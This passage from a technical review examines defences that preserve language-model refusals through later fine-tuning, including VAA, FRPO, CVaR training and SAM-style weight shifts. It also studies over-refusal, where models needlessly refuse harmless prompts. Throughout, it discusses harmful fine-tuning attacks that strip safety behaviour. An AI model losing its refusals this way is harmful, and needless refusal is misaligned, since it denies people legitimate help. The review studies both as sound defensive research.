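| Inverse-frequency sampling | 28.64% | 90.35% |

VAA lowers the harmful score by 12.9 points, and a version without groups lowers it by 6.5. The paper does not specify what the ungrouped version keeps, but presumably it applies the shifted loss and its curriculum to all 2,000 examples together. If so, about half of the benefit comes from making the whole model robust to changes in its weights, which requires neither a simulation nor group DRO.

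The other half, a difference of 6.4 points on one task, is the evidence for worst-group training. Chen and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs, and Cao and colleagues found in their own experiments that changing only the random seed often made nearly as large a difference. Chen and colleagues' results show signs of similar variation. On Qwen, the task accuracy of the model with average-loss alignment was 84.8%, 76.8% and 86.8% after one, two and three passes.

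The test set may also be smaller than stated, which would make the scores less certain. The stated number is 1,000 prompts, but nearly all the harmful scores in the main comparisons are whole multiples of 1/502, which suggests about 500. With 500 prompts, sampling error alone gives each score a standard error of about two points. The gap between 26.4% and 20.0% would then be about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, before allowing for differences between training runs. The benefit of grouping is therefore plausible but far from established, whereas the benefit of the full method appears on all four tasks and both models.

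Training on only one group at a time gives some independent support. Training on the vulnerable group alone led to a harmful score of 29.3%, against 34.0% for the invulnerable group alone, even though the vulnerable group is smaller. Chen and colleagues conclude that vulnerable examples are more informative. Both versions did worse than VAA without groups, so training seems to work better when it includes both groups.

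Inverse-frequency sampling, which favours the smaller group by a fixed amount, scored 28.6%, no better than the version without groups. On the image benchmarks, fixed balancing had achieved most of what group DRO did, but here the adaptive sampler did 8.6 points better than the fixed one, although it starts from equal probabilities. Perhaps the best proportion changes during training, or is far from the one fixed mixture that the team tried. With only two groups, a fixed mixture is a single number, so someone could try ten values between 0% and 100%. If Słowik and Bottou are right that a well-chosen mixture is usually enough, one of those values should match the adaptive sampler's score.

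Swapping the labels of 10% of the examples raised the harmful score by only 1.1 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to group DRO's tolerance of imperfect groups. This test is less informative than it looks because most labels were still correct. Dividing the examples completely at random into groups of the same sizes would show whether the simulation finds anything useful, because it would remove only the information about vulnerability and keep the sampler and the shifted loss the same.

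### Did the vulnerable group become stronger?

The third premise was that worst-group training at the alignment stage strengthens the weak groups. VAA is the most direct test of this premise so far, but the published results are inconclusive because the harmful score is an average over all test prompts. Chen and colleagues do not report separate results after fine-tuning for the vulnerable examples or for test prompts of the same kind.

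An average can hide a high rate of harmful answers in one group. For a hypothetical example, suppose 300 of 1,000 test prompts resemble the vulnerable examples, and the model answers 180 of those 300 harmfully after average-loss training.

| Test prompts | Average-loss training | If only the vulnerable group improves | If only the rest improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 like the vulnerable examples | 180 harmful | 50 harmful | 180 harmful |
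| 700 others | 150 harmful | 150 harmful | 20 harmful |
| Harmful score | 33% | 20% | 20% |

The last two columns have the same harmful score, which is close to VAA's actual score on SST-2. The method has worked as its designers intended in only one of them, because in the other the vulnerable group is as weak as before. The second case may be unlikely for a method that concentrates on the worst group, but a shifted loss that made every refusal more robust could improve the two groups in any proportion.

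With little extra compute, a developer could repeat the simulated fine-tuning on the model that VAA produced and count how many of the originally vulnerable examples turn harmful again. To test whether the improvement extends to new requests, the developer could label some safety prompts with the first simulation and keep them out of both alignment runs. Training a third model with the shifted loss but no groups would separate the effect of grouping from that of general robustness. Until someone runs these tests, the results support a narrower claim than the third premise, namely that the full method lowered the average harmful score of two 7-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning.

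The measured drawbacks were small, but they do not include over-refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples during fine-tuning made models reject harmless questions. VAA could have a similar effect because it shows the model some safety examples more often than ordinary training would. The VAA-trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 40.1%, against 39.7% for average-loss training, so VAA does not appear to cause widespread refusal of ordinary instructions. Chen and colleagues did not test the model on harmless questions that sound dangerous, which would be a harder test.

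VAA requires computation beyond its 1.5 backward passes per training step. Chen and colleagues compare that figure with two passes for Vaccine and three for Booster, and report that a full training run on a 7-billion-parameter model takes less than an hour on their four processors. Their comparison excludes the first stage, in which the developer takes a safety-trained model, fine-tunes it, and has it answer every safety prompt several times. If that first model needs its own alignment run, the total is at least 2.5 times the computation of ordinary alignment. Reusing one set of groups for several models would spread the first stage's computation across them, if the groups transfer.

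### Were the comparisons fair?

Booster did no better than average-loss training in these experiments, even though it was designed for this problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that it performs poorly when harmful examples are mixed with complex tasks such as mathematics. The amount of safety data may also be a reason. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) aligned Llama-2-7B with Booster on different numbers of safety examples, then fine-tuned it on customer data that was 20% harmful.

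| Safety examples | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K | Mean harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.1% | 40.5% | 43.5% | 39.3% |
| 2,500 | 22.5% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 25.0% |
| 4,972 | 14.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 13.1% |

Booster failed on mathematics with 1,000 examples but worked well with nearly 5,000. The 2,000 examples in the tests of VAA are near the low end of this range. The two studies also differ in that Nguyen and colleagues used LoRA and trained for more passes. Vaccine had the lowest mean harmful score of the three earlier defences in the VAA study, but in *Antibody* its mean over the four tasks was 40.9%, worse than the 33.6% for ordinary training. Li and colleagues warn that both defences depend on careful tuning and can fail with the wrong settings. The VAA paper does not describe how Vaccine and Booster were tuned.

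VAA's benefit may also depend on how much safety data a developer has. Booster's mean harmful score fell by 26 points as the safety data grew from 1,000 to 4,972 examples, much more than the ten-point difference between VAA and average-loss training. Commercial developers are likely to have far more than 2,000 safety examples. With a larger set, a model trained on the average loss might learn the vulnerable examples adequately without VAA, but the set might also contain new kinds of vulnerable example. Nobody has published results for VAA with a safety set of another size.

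The safety examples, the harmful examples in both the simulation and the customer's data, and the test prompts all come from BeaverTails, and the moderation model comes from the same project. Chen and colleagues kept the harmful examples in the simulation separate from those in the customer's data, and they describe the test prompts as unseen. But Nguyen and colleagues found that the alignment, attack and test portions overlap in the widely used versions of this data, which are the source of VAA's safety examples, and built new versions for their own experiments. If some of VAA's test prompts were also in its safety data, part of its advantage could come from better memorization of those prompts.

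Even if no examples overlap, taking the simulation's harmful data from the same source as the attack's makes the attack easier to simulate than it would be in reality. Huang and colleagues expect alignment-stage defences that train on simulated harmful data to work best against attacks with similar data. They also point out that attack data tends to differ between defence papers, which makes the published results hard to compare. However, VAA kept its advantage when the customer's data contained no harmful examples, which is harder to explain by a match between the simulated and real attacks.

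### Later work

An independent re-test of VAA would resolve several of these doubts, but none seems to have appeared by December 2026. Nguyen and colleagues describe VAA in a single sentence but do not test it. They compare their method with Vaccine, Booster and Lisa, a defence that acts during fine-tuning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares its method with the same three defences and with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' survey of ways to make alignment more robust discusses Booster, Vaccine and Vaccine's successor, T-Vaccine, but not VAA.

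Some newer studies report details that the VAA paper leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues average most of their results over three seeds. *Beyond Average Safety* also gives the spread over three seeds and breaks the harmful score down by quantile. When half of the customer's data was harmful, a model defended with Vaccine had an overall harmful score of 0.68 (standard deviation 0.025), with 0.15 at the 10th percentile and 0.96 at the 90th. The same breakdown for VAA would show whether it improved the weakest cases or only the middling ones.

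Other researchers have used simulated harmful training to choose safety examples without forming groups. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, give every safety example its own weight and adjust the weights to solve

$$\min_{w}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^{*}(w) - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta^{*}(w))\big),$$

where θ*(w) is the model that results from training on the weighted examples, L_harm is the loss on harmful answers and L_val is the loss on safety examples held out from training. The formula takes one step of harmful training and then measures how well the model still does on the held-out examples. It therefore rewards a safety example for protecting other refusals, whereas VAA singles out an example because the model forgets it. These need not be the same examples. A model might forget an odd request that has nothing in common with the others, and practising it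 would protect little else.

The gains from selection were small. With 5,000 safety examples, the harmful score was 61% when Liu and colleagues chose them by this method and 65% when they chose at random. Training on the selected part instead of the whole collection lowered the harmful score by 0.5% and was about 2.5 times faster. Adding data lowered the score more. T-Vaccine's harmful score fell from 64.3% with 1,000 examples to 51.3% with 5,000. A developer who has found vulnerable examples could write more prompts like them, which would add data where the model is weak. Chen and colleagues only changed how often they trained the model on the existing examples.

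## Making the whole policy robust to the later update

About half of VAA's benefit seemed to come from shifting the model's weights during training, which doesn't require groups. Several other methods use only these weight shifts. They train for the worst case among the models that later fine-tuning might produce, so the developer doesn't have to know which refusals are fragile.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in a method called Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO). The policy π is the model, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. A reward r(x, y) scores each answer. The aim is a policy whose average reward stays high after someone else has fine-tuned it.

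### The worst policy within reach

Let π_θ be the policy that the developer releases and Q the policy after a customer's fine-tuning. FRPO measures the change between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{Q(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

This is zero if the two policies are identical and large if Q often gives answers that π_θ almost never gives. FRPO assumes that fine-tuning keeps the divergence, averaged over prompts, within a limit ρ. It then maximises the lowest average reward that any such Q could have:

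$$\max_\theta \min_Q \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[r(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] \le \rho.$$

(The full objective also penalises moving too far from the model as it was before safety training.)

Nobody could search through every Q, but the inner problem has an exact solution. Replace the limit with a price λ on each unit of divergence. For each prompt, Q then minimises

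$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \lambda\, \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

and the minimum is at

$$Q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[e^{-r(x,y')/\lambda}\right]}.$$

This policy gives low-reward answers more often than π_θ does, and high-reward answers less often. Substituting it into the expression above leaves

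$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right],$$

which is the entropic risk of the rewards. Despite the name, higher values are better here. FRPO maximises the average of this quantity over prompts and treats λ as a setting to tune. A smaller λ corresponds to a larger ρ, and as λ grows without limit the entropic risk approaches the ordinary mean.

Suppose that two models each give four equally likely answers to a prompt, and λ is 0.2.

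| Rewards of the four answers | Mean reward | Entropic risk | Mean reward under Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For the first model, Q* raises the probability of the weakest answer from 25% to 71%. For the second, changing the probabilities of the four answers makes no difference. Ordinary training would rate the models equally, but FRPO rates the second higher.

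If the rewards vary little compared with λ, the entropic risk is approximately the mean reward minus Var(r)/(2λ). FRPO therefore favours policies that answer consistently well.

### How training estimates it

FRPO modifies GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. FRPO changes only how the update uses the scores, so it needs no extra computation.

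Estimating the logarithm from a few answers introduces bias. Sabbaghi and colleagues reduce it with the jackknife, a technique that recomputes the estimate with each answer left out in turn. Without this correction, the training curves looked the same, including the safety reward, but the model became more harmful during later fine-tuning.

Sampling can also miss rare answers. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer, with a reward of 0, once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise gives answers with a reward of 1. The exact formula with λ = 0.2 gives the harmful answer a weight of 13%. But the experiments sampled only eight answers to each prompt, and fewer than 1% of such sets of eight would have included the harmful one. Later fine-tuning could then make an answer more likely that training had never penalised.

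### Safety after benign fine-tuning

The safety experiments used Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The reward for harmful prompts came from two automatic judges of harm. A separate model scored helpfulness on the harmless prompts, which came from an over-refusal benchmark.

Models trained with FRPO and GRPO were about equally safe before further fine-tuning. That makes the comparison cleaner than the one for VAA, where the models may have differed in safety from the start.

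Sabbaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or GSM8K. In both cases, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models, and their answers were less harmful. On GSM8K, the difference was larger for Mistral, whose safety fell faster than Qwen's under either method. They averaged the results over three runs but reported them in graphs without exact values.

The researchers tried values of λ from 0.05 to 5 and chose 0.2 because it preserved the most safety reward after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The Alpaca result is therefore partly due to this tuning. They kept the same value for GSM8K, so GSM8K is the fairer test.

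Models trained with FRPO could still learn the new task. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 48.7% to 56.2% with FRPO and from 48.4% to 55.5% with GRPO. FRPO also received slightly higher rewards on the harmless prompts used in safety training. Refusing one of these prompts gets a reward near zero, and FRPO gives low rewards more influence, so it discourages over-refusal as well as harmful answers. These rewards were measured on training prompts, so a test on new prompts would be stronger evidence.

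The third downstream task was reinforcement learning with a helpfulness reward on UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts. With FRPO, smaller values of λ left the model safer but less helpful. GRPO and FRPO with λ = 2 gave the most helpful models. Answers became longer during this training, including answers to harmful requests, which became more detailed as a result.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a model to withstand small changes to its weights, is another way to prepare for fine-tuning. In one comparison on GSM8K, the customer's data also included the safety-trained model's answers to 5% of the safety prompts. FRPO with these added answers preserved more safety reward than GRPO did with or without SAM.

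### A larger effect in mathematics

The most precise results are for mathematics. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve mathematics problems, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples. The table gives the model's accuracy on a mathematics test (MATH500) and a programming test (MBPP+).

| Training in mathematics | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | MBPP+ after |
|---|---|---|---|
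| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4% | 59.3% | 61.7% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

The model retained 22 points more accuracy with the best λ than with GRPO and learned programming about as well. Choosing the best of seven values after seeing the results slightly overstates the gain, but every value of 4 or below beat GRPO by at least 11 points, while the spread across fine-tuning seeds was only two to four points. These runs used LoRA because training all the weights had substantially reduced mathematical accuracy in early experiments.

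The best λ was ten times larger in mathematics than in safety training. Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, whose standard deviation was about 0.5 in mathematics and 0.05 in safety. So a developer who changes the reward will probably have to tune λ again.

### Does the KL limit cover harmful fine-tuning?

None of these experiments included harmful fine-tuning data. The theory covers any later policy within the limit, whatever data produced it, so it applies to harmful fine-tuning only if the limit is large enough to include the resulting policy.

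The reported settings allow a rough estimate. Under the approximation for small variation, the best λ for a given limit is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{sd}(r)}{\sqrt{2\rho}}.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.05, λ = 0.2 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.03. For mathematics, a standard deviation of 0.5 and λ = 2 give the same limit. If the released model answers a prompt harmfully 1% of the time, a divergence of 0.03 is enough to raise that rate to about 4%, but raising it to 90% requires one of at least 3.8. An attack that removes most refusals would therefore be far outside the limit.

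The estimate could be wrong if a few very bad answers account for most of the variation in reward. Fine-tuning on Alpaca probably exceeded the limit too, because the divergence counts every change in wording, harmful or not. FRPO's success there suggests it can help beyond the range its theory covers, and it might also do so against harmful data. A smaller λ would in theory cover larger changes, but values below 0.2 preserved less safety reward in the Alpaca experiments.

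Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that a sensibly fine-tuned model stays close to the original because customers use small learning rates or LoRA. In their tests, raising the learning rate on Alpaca tenfold lowered safety only slightly but sharply reduced general helpfulness. An ordinary customer would want to avoid that loss of helpfulness, though an attacker might not care about it.

Even well-meaning customers may choose poor training settings. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) found that badly chosen learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps often explain the loss of safety in benign fine-tuning. A provider that runs the fine-tuning itself can prevent some of this damage by choosing better settings, without changing the released model.

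### An average over prompts

FRPO focuses on the worst answers to each prompt but averages over prompts, so the trained model can still do badly on a rare kind of prompt, as it can with average-loss training. Suppose 5% of prompts are of a fragile kind with an entropic risk of 0.40, and the rest have 0.95, for an average of 0.9225. A change that raises the common prompts to 0.96 and lowers the fragile ones to 0.25 would improve FRPO's objective, because the average rises to 0.9245.

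*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* describes a similar problem, "safety compensation", in methods that set a limit on average harm. A model can meet the limit by being too restrictive on some prompts while remaining unsafe on others.

The entropic risk can even reduce the incentive to improve answers to the worst prompts. Suppose safe answers have a reward of 1 and harmful ones 0, again with λ = 0.2.

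| Change on one prompt | Gain in mean reward | Gain in entropic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate falls from 100% to 50% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Failure rate falls from 12.5% to 0% | 0.125 | 0.59 |

A prompt that still fails half the time is easy to push back towards constant failure, so the first change brings little reward. This makes sense for protecting refusals that already work, but is less suitable for a group the model has not yet learned to refuse. The actual safety rewards varied much less than in this example, which probably weakened the effect.

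### Risk-averse training

Another way to emphasise low rewards is to optimise CVaR, the mean of the worst outcomes. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) sample answers to a batch of prompts and, later in training, update the model only on the answers with the lowest returns across the batch. If one kind of prompt produces most of these answers, most of the training is on that kind. This is closer to worst-group training than FRPO is, but like FRPO it overemphasises prompts that are difficult or scored inaccurately.

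Training starts with every answer and gradually narrows to the chosen fraction α, so the model also sees successful answers early on. With GPT-2, a small and now obsolete model, the method produced less toxic continuations of the most toxic prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The non-toxicity score (higher is better) rose from 1.69 to 2.06 on one dataset and from 2.56 to 2.83 on another.

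*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, as FRPO does with entropic risk. It trains one model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it.

Their main tests used Pythia-70M, an even smaller model. On the worst 20% of answers to a benchmark of harmful requests, a model trained for α = 0.9 scored 5.57, one trained for α = 0.1 scored 8.48, and the adjustable model scored 8.54, with higher scores again being better. Training for α = 0.1, which concentrates on the worst answers, also gave a higher score over the worst 80% of answers, at 9.14 compared with 8.74 for α = 0.9. On film reviews, however, the model trained for α = 0.9 scored higher over the worst 80%, by 0.89 to 0.79.

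Neither study fine-tuned its models for another purpose afterwards, so the results concern safety at release. The version that calculates CVaR for each prompt can still be interpreted in terms of later training, because CVaR is the worst average over all policies that make no answer more than 1/α times as likely. With α = 0.1, an answer's probability can rise at most tenfold, which would cover a harmful answer going from 1% to 10% but not to 90%.

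### Shifting weights and representations

An older family of defences changes the model itself during safety training. SAM minimises the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights,

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon),$$

where ρ is now a distance between weights. VAA's weight shift is a version of this for each group. FRPO limits the change in the model's answers instead, which is closer to what a user experiences, since two equally large shifts of the weights can affect the answers very differently.

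Other methods shift something else or simulate an attack:

| Method | What happens during safety training |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Shifts the outputs of the model's attention layers in the direction that raises the safety loss fastest |
| T-Vaccine | Does the same, but only in layers that matter for safety |
| Booster | Simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the progress it makes |
| RepNoise | Pushes the internal representations of harmful examples towards random noise |
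| TAR | Simulates several steps of harmful training, then restores safety in the attacked model |

Booster, for example, adds this penalty to the ordinary safety loss:

$$\lambda\left[L_h(\theta) - L_h\!\left(\theta - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right],$$

where L_h is the loss on harmful answers, λ is the strength of the penalty and ε is the size of the simulated step. If that step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.0, the penalty is λ. If it lowers the loss only to 2.8, the penalty is 0.2λ. Booster, RepNoise and TAR all need harmful training examples, whereas Vaccine and SAM need only safe ones.

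Like the tests of VAA, most experiments on these defences take the harmful data for training and testing from the same source. Li and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tried other sources. FRPO and SAM do not assume a particular kind of harmful data, but as a result they also protect against many changes that no customer would make.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent comparison that settles little. It trained Llama-2-7B with Vaccine, Booster or both together, then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples. The paper uses a moderation score that is lower for safer answers.

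| Defence | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moderation score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |

The combination seems to refuse least but give the safest answers. However, the test used ten prompts and one run per defence, and when the combined run was repeated, its refusals rose from 20% to 40%. As Akram and colleagues acknowledge, the differences in refusals are not statistically significant. They also did not test an undefended model, so the results do not show how much any defence helped.

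*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defences, reproduced one published result. With T-Vaccine, Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness rate of 7% after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful. T-Vaccine did much worse in the *Pharmacist* experiments, so a developer could hardly predict its performance in one set-up from its results in another.

The amount of later training matters too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested an adaptive version of SAM during the customer's fine-tuning rather than at the alignment stage. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both this method and LoRA greatly reduced the loss of safety when the customer's data had 100 examples. The model trained with SAM was easy to attack again at 5,000 examples, and the one trained with LoRA gradually became easier to attack as the data grew. Protection against small changes may therefore only delay the loss of refusals.

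Applying the shift more selectively could reduce its drawbacks. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* that shifting fewer than 0.5% of a model's neurons accounted for over 80% of the rise in its worst-case safety loss. Their method, ShaPO, restricts the shift to the 1% of neurons most closely related to safety. They tested it on new kinds of harmful prompt and on mislabelled preference data, but these tests do not measure whether safety behaviour survives later fine-tuning.

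### When to use groups as well

Making the whole policy robust should work better than grouping when fine-tuning weakens all refusals together, or when the weakest requests change with the customer's data. A fixed group would then focus training on a few examples while others weakened just as much. The general weakening that Cao and colleagues measured fits the first case. Making the whole policy robust is also easier for a developer who cannot simulate the customer's fine-tuning.

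Grouping should work better than FRPO when the model reliably loses more safety behaviour on one small kind of request than on the rest. For example, if that kind is requests in one language, FRPO could improve average retention and still leave those requests unprotected.

The two approaches can work together because one takes the worst case over prompts and the other over later policies. For FRPO, the combined objective would be

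$$\max_\theta \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in g}\left[-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]\right].$$

In the example with 5% fragile prompts, this objective would reject the change that lowered their entropic risk from 0.40 to 0.25, although plain FRPO would accept it. VAA already combines groups with a weight shift in supervised training. Yang and colleagues also found further gains from adding ShaPO to methods that take the worst case over the preference data.

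None of these studies tests FRPO with groups, and combining the two would require rewards that are comparable between groups. In the experiments by Sabbaghi and colleagues, different models scored the harmful and harmless prompts, so a stricter scorer could make its group look like the worst one.

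## What carries over to refusal training

In refusal training, some requests have no settled label, whereas every image in Waterbirds and CelebA has one. The language model, unlike the image classifier, is also fine-tuned again between training and testing.

### Refusals that the model learns too quickly

Group weights probably stop mattering early for stock refusals, since a model can learn one within about 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues measured this by how closely the model's text matched the refusal, on both training and held-out prompts, rather than by its loss. If a model always writes its most probable token, its text matches perfectly once each correct token has the highest probability, even if that probability is only 0.6. The loss may therefore take somewhat longer to vanish.

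The loss measurements are from the start of training, on four harmful prompts with different target answers. The gradient is for the output layer of Llama-3-8B.

| Target answer | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
| Natural answer specific to the prompt | 1.23 | 7.3 |

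These differences would distort group DRO's weights. Suppose a developer pairs one category of harmful request with a fixed refusal and another with natural answers. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, the first update would put 94% of the weight on the fixed refusals. Once the model had learned them, their loss would be near zero. The natural answers would still have a loss of perhaps 1, because no model can fully predict varied text, so the weight would move to them. The weights would not depend on which refusals were fragile at either point.

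One remedy is to change the target answers. Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, pairing the harmful ones with either fixed refusals or natural answers that explained the harm. They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca. The table gives the rate of harmful answers.

| Model | Target answers | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
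| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 |

Training on natural answers left every model 16 to 19 points safer after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but on Qwen and Mistral, most or all of that advantage was already there before that fine-tuning. Only Llama clearly kept more of the safety behaviour it had learned. Another remedy is a loss that does not vanish, such as VAA's shifted loss.

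Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, so it gets no gradient if they are all equal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculate how often this happens when the reward is simply 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance that G sampled answers include both kinds is

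$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If each answer is safe with probability p, a set of eight includes both safe and unsafe answers, and so provides a gradient, 99% of the time at p = 0.5 but only 8% of the time at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. The missing gradient does no harm where the model is already safe, but where the model almost always fails, it has the most to learn and gets almost no training signal. A worst-group sampler would not fix this, because a set of entirely unsafe answers has no gradient to upweight. In experiments with ordinary GRPO, about half of the sets of eight answers were entirely unsafe.

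The Beacon method adds supervised training on a safe reference answer, which gives a gradient even when all the sampled answers fail. Adding this training raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7%. But a version without reference answers reached 50.4% when it used Beacon's separate treatment of harmless prompts, so it is unclear how much the reference answers contributed.

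### Harmless requests need a group of their own

If the training objective contains only harmful prompts, a model that refuses everything has the lowest possible loss, whether the developer uses the average or the worst group. The objective therefore needs a group of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. For example, suppose a developer can choose between three models:

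| Model | Common harmful requests answered | Fragile harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 8% | 12% |

With only the two harmful groups, the worst-group criterion selects A. With all three groups, it selects C, whose worst error rate is 12%, compared with 20% for B and 100% for A. This comparison gives needless refusals and harmful answers equal weight. If the developer counts each needless refusal double, C's worst figure becomes 24% and the criterion selects B. So even with the third group included, the developer still has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

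The example uses error rates. If group DRO used raw token loss instead, it would eventually put nearly all its weight on the harmless group, whose long and varied answers are harder to predict, and almost none on refusals. Using excess loss would reduce this problem, as would a reward based on whether the model made the right decision.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues report the same reversal as in the example. The table gives their figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a reasoning model. The harmful requests come from HarmBench and the harmless lookalikes from XSTest.

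| Training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 0.4% | 52.3% |
| DirectRefusal (supervised) | 32.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 18.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Beacon | 20.9% | 0.4% | 20.9% |

GRPO gave the fewest harmful answers of the four, but Beacon did best when each was judged by the worse of its two groups. On two other collections of harmful requests, Beacon gave fewer harmful answers than GRPO. With DirectRefusal, the model refused half of the harmless prompts and still answered a third of the harmful ones, so needless refusals do not guarantee safety.

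Beacon scores the two kinds of prompt differently. For a harmful prompt, the reward is the answer's safety score. For a harmless one, it is

$$\min\left(r_s,\; \frac{r_s + r_u + r_o}{3}\right),$$

where r_s, r_u and r_o are scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. A refusal that scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty gets 0.6 instead of 1.0. Beacon also penalises the model for moving away from its original answers, measured by KL divergence, but only on harmless prompts. On Qwen3-8B, the model needlessly refused 14.4% of the XSTest prompts with neither of these measures, 6.6% with the separate rewards, 7.8% with the penalty and 1.2% with both.

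Other papers from 2026 also treat harmful and harmless prompts differently. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) trains refusals on harmful prompts while disturbing the model's internal activations, and applies a KL penalty on harmless prompts. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) weight their KL penalty more heavily than any other term because they consider general ability the easiest thing to damage. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) balances harmful and harmless data with a single coefficient between 0 and 1. Needless refusals remain common without such measures. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that models trained with ORPO, a form of preference training, refused 31.6% of XSTest prompts.

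All these methods fix the balance in advance, whereas group DRO would adjust it during training. Adjusting it would be most useful if the developer divided both kinds of prompt into many categories, since with only two groups it is easy to try several fixed balances.

### Prompts that people disagree about

Whether a bird is a waterbird doesn't depend on who labels it, but careful annotators may disagree about whether a model should explain how a particular poison works. Methods that give more weight to errors can easily end up emphasizing examples with disputed labels instead of real weaknesses in the model.

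Suppose the training data contains 100 borderline prompts that the model cannot tell apart, and annotators marked 60 for refusal and 40 for an answer. Ordinary training would make the model refuse with probability 0.6. Since refusal is its most likely response, JTT would count the 40 prompts marked for an answer as errors. If JTT repeated each of them ten times, the final model would train on 400 examples of answering and 60 of refusing. It would then answer about 87% of the time, although most of the prompts were marked for refusal and it still could not tell them apart.

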